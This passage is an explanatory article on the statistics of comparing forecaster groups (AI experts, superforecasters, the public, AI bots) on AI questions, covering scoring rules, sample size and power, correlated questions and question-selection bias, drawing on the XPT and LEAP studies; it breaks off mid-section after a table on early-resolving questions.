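# How to test whether one group of forecasters beats another on AI

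## What is being compared, and what counts as doing better

To compare groups of forecasters, researchers ask them the same questions about the future, wait until the outcomes are known, and check which group's predictions were closer. For artificial intelligence (AI), the groups are usually people who work on the technology, generalists who have predicted accurately on other subjects, and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and test predictions, has run two large studies that allow such comparisons: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025.

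The groups often disagree about AI. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the generalists put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. A government deciding how soon to prepare might act quite differently depending on which number it used. The public can also differ from the experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

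People who expect fast change can cite those who build and study AI systems, since they see new results early. Doubters can cite forecasters who have been right before, and add that researchers may overrate their own field. Both arguments sound sensible, and a fair test would show how much each group deserves to be trusted, at least on questions that can be answered within a few years.

### Who is in each group

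The label "superforecaster" comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Forecasters in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year earned the name. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann note that the founding research used the Brier score, an error measure explained below, to identify them. A smaller number qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose operator adds the site's strongest performers to the list.

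A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, recounted in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not about as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. But that record is in geopolitics, over periods of less than a year, so a comparison has to test whether the superforecasters' advantage carries over to AI.

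Domain experts get in by another door. LEAP's organisers went looking for the people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, in four communities:

- computer scientists, mainly top-cited authors and those with top-rated papers at leading AI conferences;
- economists, including authors of much-cited work on AI and technology;
- industry staff who contributed to leading models or work at heavily funded AI companies;
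- research staff at institutions that work on AI policy.

Superforecasters qualify by having predicted other things well and experts by knowing AI well, so neither group has had to show that it can forecast AI. Any gap between their results mixes differences in forecasting skill with differences in subject knowledge. The labels also reflect how people were recruited more than their skills and knowledge, since an AI researcher with a superforecaster's record would fit both.

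The experts in XPT came from several fields, because the tournament covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. A biosecurity specialist answering a question about AI benchmarks is a generalist on that question, so FRI's accuracy comparison looked at experts on questions within their own domain.

"The public" is an even looser label. XPT's accuracy study used a sample of educated people. LEAP's public panel consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier FRI projects, and the organisers reweight their answers to match the US population on traits such as age, income and party. Reweighting can correct the share of older Republicans in the sample, for example, but it can't make the participants less keen on surveys. A group that beats either sample has therefore beaten fairly attentive members of the public.

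AI systems have recently become another group to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that they now probably match superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Tests that include AI systems face the same design problems.

### The two studies

XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. FRI counted 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts; some forum summaries swap the two figures. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, came from psychologist Philip Tetlock's team and described three horizons: under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. The tournament had 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 were known by 2025. Those 38 included questions on AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do), renewable energy,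 carbon capture and weapons.

The tournament was also designed to have participants exchange arguments, and it rewarded them for persuading others as well as for being accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side's views changed materially over four months of discussion, but the forecasts still come from people who had read each other's arguments.

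LEAP is a panel, so the same people answer repeated surveys. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions, and a new wave goes out about once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) plans to continue for at least three years. Any single wave draws fewer people than the whole panel. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, reports 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The panel had reached its eighth wave by the time of FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which also reports the first repeat of a question from the opening wave.

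Forecasters in LEAP give three kinds of answer. For some questions, they give the probability of an event, such as AI solving or substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics. For others, they give a range for a number, usually as 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A forecaster's 75th percentile is the value she thinks the outcome has a 75% chance of staying below. For the rest, they give a single best estimate. FRI checks most answers against outside data, but it checks some against what the panel itself later reports, which is a different kind of test.

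### Forecasts and scores

A forecast here is a probability or a set of percentiles attached to a question that has a deadline and a stated rule for deciding the answer. "AI will transform science" is not a forecast in this sense, because two people could disagree forever about whether it came true. Forecasts can be scored only after the question is resolved, which means that the deadline has passed and someone has applied the rule.

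Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a simple case. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had collected forecasts of the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems repair faults in real software. The best score was 72% when the question opened, and the outcome was close to 80%. Many forecasts were near 90%, about ten points too high.

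For yes-or-no questions the commonest measure is the Brier score. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, with *o* equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is then

(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. XPT supplies a real example. Participants forecast the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. The Brier scores are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 for the superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 for the experts. Both are dreadful, and the experts' is a little less so.

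The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and lower is again better. With natural logarithms, the same two forecasts score −ln(0.023) = 3.77 and −ln(0.086) = 2.45. The experts do better on both measures, but their score is about 13% lower than the superforecasters' under Brier and 35% lower under the log score. The two rules differ most on extreme forecasts. A forecaster who says 0% to something that then happens gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, and can recover on later questions, but the log score of that forecast is infinite, so later questions can't make up for it.

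Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects to score best by stating what she believes. Suppose she believes an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 10% to sound hard-headed, it worsens to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. In general, stating *p* when she believes *q* worsens her expected Brier score by exactly (*p* − *q*)². This matters for comparing groups because an improper rule could reward whichever group was more willing to exaggerate. LEAP ties part of its rewards to proper rules for this reason, whereas many earlier surveys of AI researchers paid people only for taking part.

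Percentile forecasts need their own scoring rule. A standard rule multiplies the distance between forecast and outcome by a weight that depends on the percentile and on whether the outcome is above or below the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 28% as the 75th percentile for the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030. If the true figure is 40%, the penalty is 0.75 × 12 = 9 points. If it is 16%, the penalty is only 0.25 × 12 = 3 points, because the forecaster gave a 75% chance that the figure would be below 28%.

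### What "experts beat generalists" can mean

A headline that one group beat another could rest on any of three claims. The average member may have been more accurate. The group's aggregate forecast, a single forecast made by combining its members' answers (often their median), may have been more accurate. Or its best members may have outdone the other group's best. The claims can disagree even on one question. Suppose that two groups of three people forecast an event, and that it happens:

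| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' forecasts | 60%, 60%, 60% | 20%, 65%, 95% |
| Average of the members' Brier scores | 0.16 | 0.255 |
| Brier score of the median forecast | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Best member's Brier score | 0.16 | 0.0025 |

Group A has the better average member. Group B has the better median and the better star.

Results from real tournaments can also support either the claim that humans still win or the claim that they no longer do, depending on the comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, between ten professional forecasters and a field of AI bots, on questions of all kinds. As a team, the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. They led a team of all 274 bots by about 12 points per question. As individuals,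 four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

Comparing one group's median forecast with the other group's typical member is worse still, because that mismatch could easily decide the winner. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the institute had compared a single AI model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The objection is reasonable, because taking a median itself improves accuracy. In XPT, combining participants' forecasts by their median raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. The differences between superforecasters and experts were much smaller than that and not statistically significant.

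Superforecasters earned their reputation for individual accuracy. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) point out that earlier studies of them had looked only at individual performance, and instead examine the aggregate forecasts of small elite crowds. Strong individual records don't guarantee that a group's median will beat another group's median by the same margin, because people who reason alike also make similar mistakes.

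Comparing the best member of each group can mislead if the researcher picks them after seeing the scores, because top scores depend heavily on luck and the larger group has more chances at a lucky one. If everyone in LEAP had identical skill and scores varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best of 60 superforecasters would score about 2.3 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,400 members of the public about 3.3. The public would then appear to contain the best forecaster in the study. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the best forecasters on one set of questions and comparing them on another.

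The right comparison between groups depends on how the forecasts will be used. A journalist who calls one AI researcher relies on the group's average member. A ministry that commissions a panel relies on the panel's combined forecast. A firm hiring a forecaster needs the group's best members to be better, and needs to be able to identify them in advance.

A group can also beat its rival without forecasting well, so a study needs to compare the groups with a simple rule too, such as assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. FRI compared XPT's participants with both rules, and individual forecasters failed to beat either. There was weak evidence that their median forecast outperformed the no-change rule, and no evidence that it outperformed the trend rule. On Epoch's software question, a forecast that repeated the opening score of 72% would have been off by about eight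 points, slightly less than forecasts of 90%.

Losing to a no-change forecast is less embarrassing than it sounds. FRI explains that many XPT questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly, and "no change" is hard to beat on such questions. But some AI questions have gone the other way. A strict no-change rule would have given AI zero probability of winning a gold medal in mathematics, and would have received the infinite log score described above. The comparison should still include simple rules, because if experts beat generalists but both lose to a straight-line projection, a policymaker should consult the projection first.

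### The ideal comparison

With unlimited money and patience, a researcher would draw the test questions at random from a large pool of questions about AI, each with an exact rule for resolving it. Everyone in every group would answer all of them. If people could skip questions, cautious forecasters would leave out the hard ones, and their average scores would make them look better than they are.

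Everyone would also answer on the same date. AI news arrives weekly, and someone who forecasts a benchmark score the day after a new model comes out has an easier task than someone who answered a month earlier. All participants would get the same background material and spend about the same time on it. Nobody would see or discuss anyone else's forecast until everyone had submitted theirs. Otherwise, one group's knowledge would influence the other's answers, and the study couldn't compare how well each group forecasts on its own.

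The comparison also needs many independent outcomes. Ten questions about ten mathematics benchmarks may all depend on whether one strong model appears before the deadline, in which case they provide little more information than a single question.

No study of AI experts meets all of these conditions. XPT put its questions to both groups over the same months but encouraged them to argue. LEAP also gives its groups common questions and the same background data, but its second wave stayed open from 18 August to 15 September 2025, so late respondents could have seen news that early ones had not. The groups also differed in effort, with the median superforecaster spending 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the ideal. It gave skilled forecasters, the public and AI language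 models questions from one random subset, none of which had an answer when the forecasters saw it. But it compares people with machines, and its questions range well beyond AI.

Whether the groups need equal information and equal effort depends on what the test is for. A psychologist who wants to know which group has better judgement must equalise both. A minister who only wants to know which group to consult might prefer not to, since an expert's inside knowledge and a superforecaster's extra hour of work are part of what he would be getting. An unequal test is fair for his purpose, provided that the groups would work under the same conditions as in the test when he consulted them. The psychologist, however, could not tell from the result whether the winning group did better because of its judgement, its information or its effort.

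## How many resolved questions a comparison needs

Luck has a large effect on scores over only ten or twenty resolved questions, so the weaker group could score higher even if every group had the same information and worked equally hard. Recruiting more people doesn't help much, because a thousand forecasters who answer ten questions are still scored against only ten outcomes.

XPT's question about the International Mathematical Olympiad shows that a single outcome can decide which group scores better. The experts led by about 0.12 on the Brier score because AI systems reached gold level. If the systems had fallen a few points short, the superforecasters would have led by about 0.007. Adding another 80 experts with similar views would not have changed either margin.

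Counting forecasts instead of questions can hide how little data a comparison has. If all 169 XPT participants had answered all 38 questions that resolved, they would have made 6,422 forecasts. Treating those as separate observations would make the margin of error far too small, because the forecasts share only 38 outcomes.

Scores also tend to vary more between questions than between forecasters. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), an analysis of seven language models' forecasts, the question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the model for 0.5%. Seven models is a small sample, and people may well differ more than these models did, so the gap could be smaller for human groups.

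The number of people in a group matters when it is very small. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a literature review, found surprisingly few studies that compared experts with generalists, and some of those had too few experts to produce a good combined forecast. A larger group has a steadier median, but once the median is steady, adding people gives no more evidence about whether it was right.

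### Comparing the groups question by question

The usual test looks at the difference between the two groups' scores on each question:

1. Take one aggregate forecast from each group, score both, and subtract group B's Brier score from group A's. Call the result for question *i* the gap, *dᵢ*. A negative gap means that A did better.
2. Average the gaps over all *n* questions.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the gaps, *s*, which measures how much they vary from question to question.
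4. Divide *s* by √*n*. This is the standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves the average gap.
5. Divide the average gap by the standard error. If the result is beyond about 2 in either direction, two equally accurate groups would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time, and researchers call it significant at the 5% level. (With very few questions the cutoff is higher.)

Subtracting first makes the test much sharper. Suppose that two groups score as follows:

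| Question | Group A's Brier score | Group B's Brier score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

Group A averages 0.28 and group B 0.30. The second question surprised everyone, so each group's scores vary widely, and the standard error of either average is about 0.19. Comparing the two averages using those standard errors would show no clear difference. But the gap between the groups hardly varies from question to question, so the standard error of the average gap is only 0.004. Karger and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary model that beats another by a constant amount on every question, which a paired test will detect however small the amount is.

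*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, also describes a version of the test that doesn't assume the average gap follows a normal distribution. Analysts shift all the gaps so that they average zero, as they would if the two forecasters were equally good. They then draw 10,000 random samples from the shifted gaps and average each one. If few of those averages are as large as the real one, luck is a poor explanation for it.

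Researchers can estimate the role of luck before any question resolves. For a yes/no question with outcome *o* (1 or 0), and forecasts *a* and *b*, the gap works out as

*d* = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b* − 2*o*)

so a question on which the groups agree contributes nothing. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives a limit from this. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ (the root mean square of their differences), luck in the outcomes gives the average gap a standard deviation of at most δ/√*n*. For forecasters who typically differ by ten percentage points, that is 0.01 over 100 questions, and a gap above 0.02 would be hard to put down to chance.

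MacKay's limit covers only luck in how a given set of questions turned out. A researcher who claims that experts are better on AI questions in general also has to allow for luck in which questions the study included. The standard error in step 4 allows for both if the questions are a fair sample.

### How many are enough

Suppose that one group really is better, by 0.02 on the Brier score, and that the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15. A lead of 0.02 is large enough to matter. It is roughly the difference between a forecaster who misses the true probabilities by 10 points and one who misses by 17, since their expected Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.03 worse than they would get by knowing the true probabilities. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports about the same gap on one set of questions between superforecasters, at about 0.039, and the best AI system,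 at 0.059.

With XPT's 38 resolved questions, the standard error is 0.15/√38 = 0.024, which is larger than the lead. The worse group would come out ahead about one time in five. The test's power, meaning its chance of finding a real difference, would be about 13%. A result would be significant only if the observed gap were at least 0.048, more than twice the true one, so significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the difference.

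Researchers often aim for 80% power. The number of questions needed is then

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / gap)² = (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 441

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the gap quadruples the requirement.

No study of AI experts comes near 441 questions. LEAP asks five or six a month, so it would need about 80 monthly waves, or nearly seven years, to ask that many. Its median expert takes 44 minutes per survey, and at that pace each expert would spend about 59 hours answering. The three years that LEAP's organisers have promised would yield about 200 questions, some of which won't resolve until 2030.

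Tests of AI systems can more easily include many questions, because software can answer hundreds in an afternoon. The Forecasting Research Institute lists a system on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its forecasts on one type of question have resolved, and argues, based on its own analysis, that these early rankings are robust. Good Judgment, which has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Four Google DeepMind models stood above the superforecaster median in March 2026 but only one did in April, a change Good Judgment calls "noise in a small sample".

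With the standard deviation assumed above, 225 independent questions give a standard error of 0.01. Systems close to the superforecasters' level would cross the median by luck fairly often, which supports Good Judgment's complaint. But the drop in April could also be luck, so it doesn't show that the models were worse.

### When one event settles several questions

These calculations all assume that the questions are independent, but one strong new model can settle several benchmark questions at once. The group that expected faster progress then gains on all of them, so the comparison counts one success as several.

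Suppose that the questions come in clusters of *m*, and that any two gaps in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a cluster's total has *m* terms for the gaps themselves and *m*(*m* − 1) for the pairs, so it comes to

*ms*² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*s*² = *ms*²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Without correlation it would be just *ms*². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of questions by it gives the effective number. For clusters of five with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The study then needs three times as many questions:

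| True gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed | Questions needed in clusters of five, correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | about 210 |
| 0.02 | 441 | about 1,320 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | about 5,290 |

At the same rate, 38 questions would count as about 13 independent ones. XPT's four AI benchmark outcomes would count as 1.6 if they formed one cluster.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption and could be too high. The measured correlation was lower in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of language models' research ideas. Its 1,200 comparisons fell into 200 clusters of six that shared the same background reading. Resampling whole clusters instead of single comparisons widened the margins of error by 11% to 27%, which implies a correlation of only about 0.05 to 0.12, and didn't change the ranking of the models. I would expect a higher correlation for AI, because the same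 event can decide several benchmark questions, whereas these comparisons shared reading material.

Even a low correlation greatly reduces the effective number of questions if it holds between every pair in a study. The effective number is then *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ. If the gaps on all AI questions resolving in one period were correlated at 0.1, a thousand questions would provide less information than ten independent ones. Adding more benchmarks from that period couldn't raise the effective number above ten. The researcher needs outcomes from several periods, including some in which progress beats expectations and some in which it falls short.

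Most published tests leave this problem open. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that ForecastBench's tests treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate confidence. The variety of subjects and sources reassures them somewhat, but a study confined to AI couldn't rely on that variety. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, a forum post on a contest between bots and professional forecasters, proposes running a weighted version of the test that gives correlated questions less weight, so that near-duplicates don't dominate the result. Researchers would still have to choose the weights, and should do so before seeing which group is ahead.

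### What XPT's first 38 outcomes showed

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had almost identical accuracy on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations of participants' accuracy, which was not statistically significant. An improvement of that size would move a participant from the median to about the 57th percentile.

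The sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So the 38 questions were enough to detect a large difference in accuracy, even if they were too few to detect a small one. This gap was about ten times the gap between one XPT group and another. Other things being equal, detecting a gap a tenth the size takes a hundred times as many questions.

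The Forecasting Research Institute describes four AI outcomes in its summary and mentions other indicators of AI progress, but doesn't say how many of the 38 questions were about AI. If half were, the comparison on AI would use 19 outcomes and have a standard error of 0.034 in the example above, before any allowance for correlation.

Opposite results in different fields could also cancel out in the overall score. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the four AI outcomes, while superforecasters came closer on the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air. A near-tie across all subjects is compatible with either a real expert lead on AI or no lead in any field.

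### Why a tie in the test is not a tie in skill

The Forecasting Research Institute described these results as "overall performance parity" when it announced them. That is a fair description of the scores, but a claim that the groups have equal ability needs more evidence, because a test with 13% power will usually find no significant difference whether or not there is one.

Suppose 38 questions produced an average gap of exactly zero between superforecasters and experts, with a standard error of 0.024. The 95% confidence interval would run from −0.048 to +0.048. The data would therefore be consistent with superforecasters being better or worse than experts by 0.048, twice the gap that Good Judgment reports between superforecasters and the best AI.

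To support a claim that two groups are equally good, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test two hypotheses, that group A is better by more than the margin and that group B is better by more than the margin. They can call the groups equivalent only if they reject both. At the 5% level, this means checking that the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

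With an equivalence margin of 0.02 and the earlier standard deviation of 0.15, the 90% interval from 38 questions extends 0.040 on either side of the estimate, so no result could establish equivalence, not even an observed gap of zero. The test needs at least 153 independent questions to have any chance of success. For an 80% chance when the groups really are equal, it needs about 480, slightly more than it takes to detect a difference of 0.02. If the questions fall in the correlated clusters, it needs about 1,440.

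The margin should come from the decision at stake, such as how much worse a panel could be before a ministry would stop paying for it. It also has to suit the questions. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a group says 10%. The group's expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by (0.10 − 0.01)², or about 0.008, which is well inside a margin of 0.02. In a test of such questions, the group would count as equivalent to a perfect forecaster even though it overstated every risk tenfold. XPT had many questions about unlikely events, so a margin in Brier points could be too wide there.

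### Getting more out of the same questions

One remedy is to ask for numerical forecasts where possible. In 2024 green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. A yes/no question about whether the cost would fall below $5 would have shown that both groups favored the wrong answer. The numerical forecasts also show that the experts' median was off by $1 more than the superforecasters'.

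Numerical questions can give much more information than yes/no questions. If outcomes are normally distributed around the forecasts, recording only whether each outcome was above or below its forecast loses 36% of the information about the average error. The loss rises to about 78% if the yes/no threshold is so extreme that only one outcome in 20 passes it, and 100 numerical questions would then give as much information as about 450 yes/no questions.

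With numerical forecasts, however, the size of one group's advantage can depend on the scale used to measure error. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 and experts 0.60. The superforecasters' error was about half the experts' in tonnes, but only about 15% smaller on a logarithmic scale, because their forecast was 32 times the actual amount and the experts' was 60 times. Researchers have to choose the scale in advance, and they have to convert dollars, tonnes and benchmark points to a common scale before averaging. Numerical questions can also still be correlated, since one new model can affect every benchmark.

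For forecasts made at regular intervals, economists use a test of equal predictive accuracy that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It works like the paired test but allows for gaps that are correlated over time. It replaces *s*² with *s*² plus twice the sum of the covariances between gaps one period apart, two periods apart, and so on. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring periods and halves with each further period, the variance triples, as it did for the clusters of five.

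The test suits quarterly forecasts of inflation better than forecasts of AI. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, note that it relies on a large-sample approximation and assumes stationarity, which means roughly that the process behaves the same way over time. AI progress has not met that assumption, and XPT's 38 outcomes, on subjects from weapons to hydrogen, don't form a regular series.

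Checking the results repeatedly creates a different problem. Questions resolve over years, and researchers tend to publish an update after each new batch. If they run an ordinary test at the 5% significance level at each of five equally spaced updates, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference between equally good groups is about 14%. Researchers who stop at the first significant result would therefore declare a false winner more often than the 5% level suggests.

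Choe and Ramdas offer a method that stays valid however often someone checks the results. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each question against the claim that group A is no better than group B on average. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore evidence against the claim at the 5% level. The same mathematics gives a confidence interval after every question, with a 95% probability that every interval contains the true average gap up to that point.

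A test of the method on 25,165 baseball games compared betting odds with forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight. The odds had a better Brier score, by 0.0006 to 0.0027, and the imaginary gambler's dollar grew to $2,979. The odds' lead became clear only after about 10,000 games.

AI forecasting has far fewer outcomes than that, and protecting against repeated looks makes the interval wider. The simplest of Choe and Ramdas's formulas, tuned to work best at 38 questions, gives an interval that extends about 0.49 on either side of the observed gap, ten times as wide as the ordinary one. Another version adapts to the variance in the data, and its interval narrows faster over a long series. Both also assume that each forecast comes just before its outcome, but XPT's participants forecast in 2022 on questions that resolved up to three years later. Choe and Ramdas describe finding a more powerful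 test and a matching interval for forecasts made well ahead as an open problem. Researchers with a few dozen questions would do better to test once, on a date announced in advance.

The most direct remedy is to write far more questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) used AI systems to generate and resolve 1,499 questions, more than the 1,320 required above. But outside forecasters judged about 8% of a sample too ambiguous or flawed to use, and questions drawn repeatedly from the same data sources tend to be highly correlated. Human experts would also have to answer all the questions, which would take each expert about 200 hours at LEAP's pace.

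### Why the best forecaster may not win

Luck matters even more in a tournament with many entrants. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests of 100 yes/no questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. He measured skill by the typical distance between a contestant's forecasts and the true probabilities. In a contest between only two people, the better forecaster won about 75% of the time if their typical error was five percentage points smaller, and about 90% of the time if it was ten points smaller.

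Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. When he made everyone less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, but most winners still came from outside the top few.

If every event has a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster says 50% each time and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. MacKay calculates that it would take 400 questions to cut that chance to about 2%. In a field of 300, many people make errors of this kind or larger, and a few will repeatedly err in the right direction by luck. The best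 forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score and none of them is a lucky outlier.

MacKay won his mathematics department's prediction tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. His margin over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' probabilities was 0.002. By his rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

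So in a contest between experts and superforecasters, producing the winner is only weak evidence that a group is more accurate. The simulations may overstate the problem, because Aldous assumed that contestants' errors were independent. Real forecasters read the same news and often err together, as he acknowledges, which makes it harder to win by luck. Mellers and colleagues also found that superforecasters, who were picked for their scores in one year, stayed accurate across hundreds of questions in later years. That would be very unlikely if luck alone had put them at the top.

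## How the choice of questions can favour one group

Asking more questions reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a biased choice of questions. If experts are unusually good at predicting benchmark scores, a study with a thousand benchmark questions will show a convincing expert lead. That lead might disappear on questions about jobs or electricity.

The choice of questions can favour one group even if nobody intends it to. A question counts towards the scores only if someone thinks of it, writes a rule for resolving it, judges it worth asking and keeps it in the study, and its outcome is known by the time researchers compute the scores. Questions drop out at every stage, and those that remain can suit one group better than the other.

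### From an idea to a question in the study

People tend to propose questions about what they know. In LEAP's first wave, experts named what they saw as AI's main cognitive limitations. FRI turned their answers into a list of seven, including made-up information and poor long-term memory, and then asked what share of the expert panel would call each one serious by the end of 2030. Experts therefore supplied the list, and their opinions will also determine the answer. Superforecasters have to predict the views of people they may never have met. They may do it well, but the experts start with an advantage they wouldn't have on a question about taxis.

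Funders can also keep a question out of a tournament. XPT's main tournament didn't ask about catastrophic risk from engineered pathogens because, as Rose Hadshar and FRI explain, its funders feared spreading dangerous information. Most participants answered the question in a separate survey afterwards. Funders could well object for the same reason to a detailed question about how AI might help someone make a pathogen, a subject specialists might know far more about than generalists.

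An idea that these people accept still needs a resolution rule, which is much easier to write for a benchmark. Epoch AI, for example, reports scores on FrontierMath, its set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. AI's effects are harder to measure. When LEAP asked how many American work hours generative AI would assist, it showed forecasters a baseline of 2% from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Driverless ride-hailing had no official figure, so FRI estimated its share at 0.27%. It divided the number of daily rides with Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which was about 36,000, by an estimated 13.6 million daily rides nationwide.

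*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that tournament questions, with their clear-cut terms, don't represent messy real situations. When comparing groups, such questions may also favour one side. In XPT, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the four AI outcomes that FRI highlighted, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. AI experts also generally predicted somewhat earlier dates for capability milestones, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. If AI systems keep improving faster than firms adopt them, people who expect rapid change will do well on questions about benchmarks and badly on questions about work hours. XPT did ask about social effects, such as labour force participation in rich countries, but some of those questions won't resolve until 2030.

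Organisers also skip questions whose answers look obvious, and experts and superforecasters may disagree about which those are. On XPT's Olympiad question, superforecasters put the chance of gold in 2025 at 2.3%, while experts put it at 8.6%. An organiser who dropped questions with forecasts below 5% would have dropped this one after testing it on superforecasters but kept it after testing it on experts.

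The same kind of filter can help people who expect little to change. *Long range subjective probability* scored old forecasts from Philip Tetlock's research on expert political judgement, using subjects chosen because they change slowly: national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. That made sense for a study of whether anyone can predict events decades ahead. Applied to AI, the same rule would select questions about whatever was changing slowly, and forecasters who expected stability would look skilled.

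Researchers sometimes drop questions after people have answered them. LEAP's third wave included a question on how much lesson time American schoolchildren would spend with AI tutoring tools, but forecasters read it in opposite ways, so Murphy and colleagues left it out. Dropping a question is fairly harmless before the outcome is known. But once researchers know which group would gain from dropping a question, they may look harder for flaws in the questions that count against the result they prefer.

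A rule can favour one group of forecasters even when it is written in advance. FRI may adjust or disqualify a FrontierMath result if there is evidence that leaked problems substantially raised a model's score. This precaution is sensible, but it can only lower or remove surprisingly high scores, so it can only disadvantage forecasters who expected fast progress.

### Questions that resolve early

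A question about whether AI will reach some milestone by 2030 can resolve early if AI reaches it, but it normally can't resolve as a failure until the deadline passes. If researchers score only the questions that have resolved by 2025, they will therefore include milestones AI has already reached and leave out those still pending.

Suppose a study asks about ten milestones, all due by 2030. A fast group gives each one a 60% chance and a slow group gives each one 30%. AI reaches three of them by 2025 and a fourth by 2030. The average Brier scores are:

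| When and what researchers score | Fast group | Slow group |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, the three resolved questions | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 2025, treating the seven pending questions as failures | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 2030, all ten questions | 0.28 | 0.25 |

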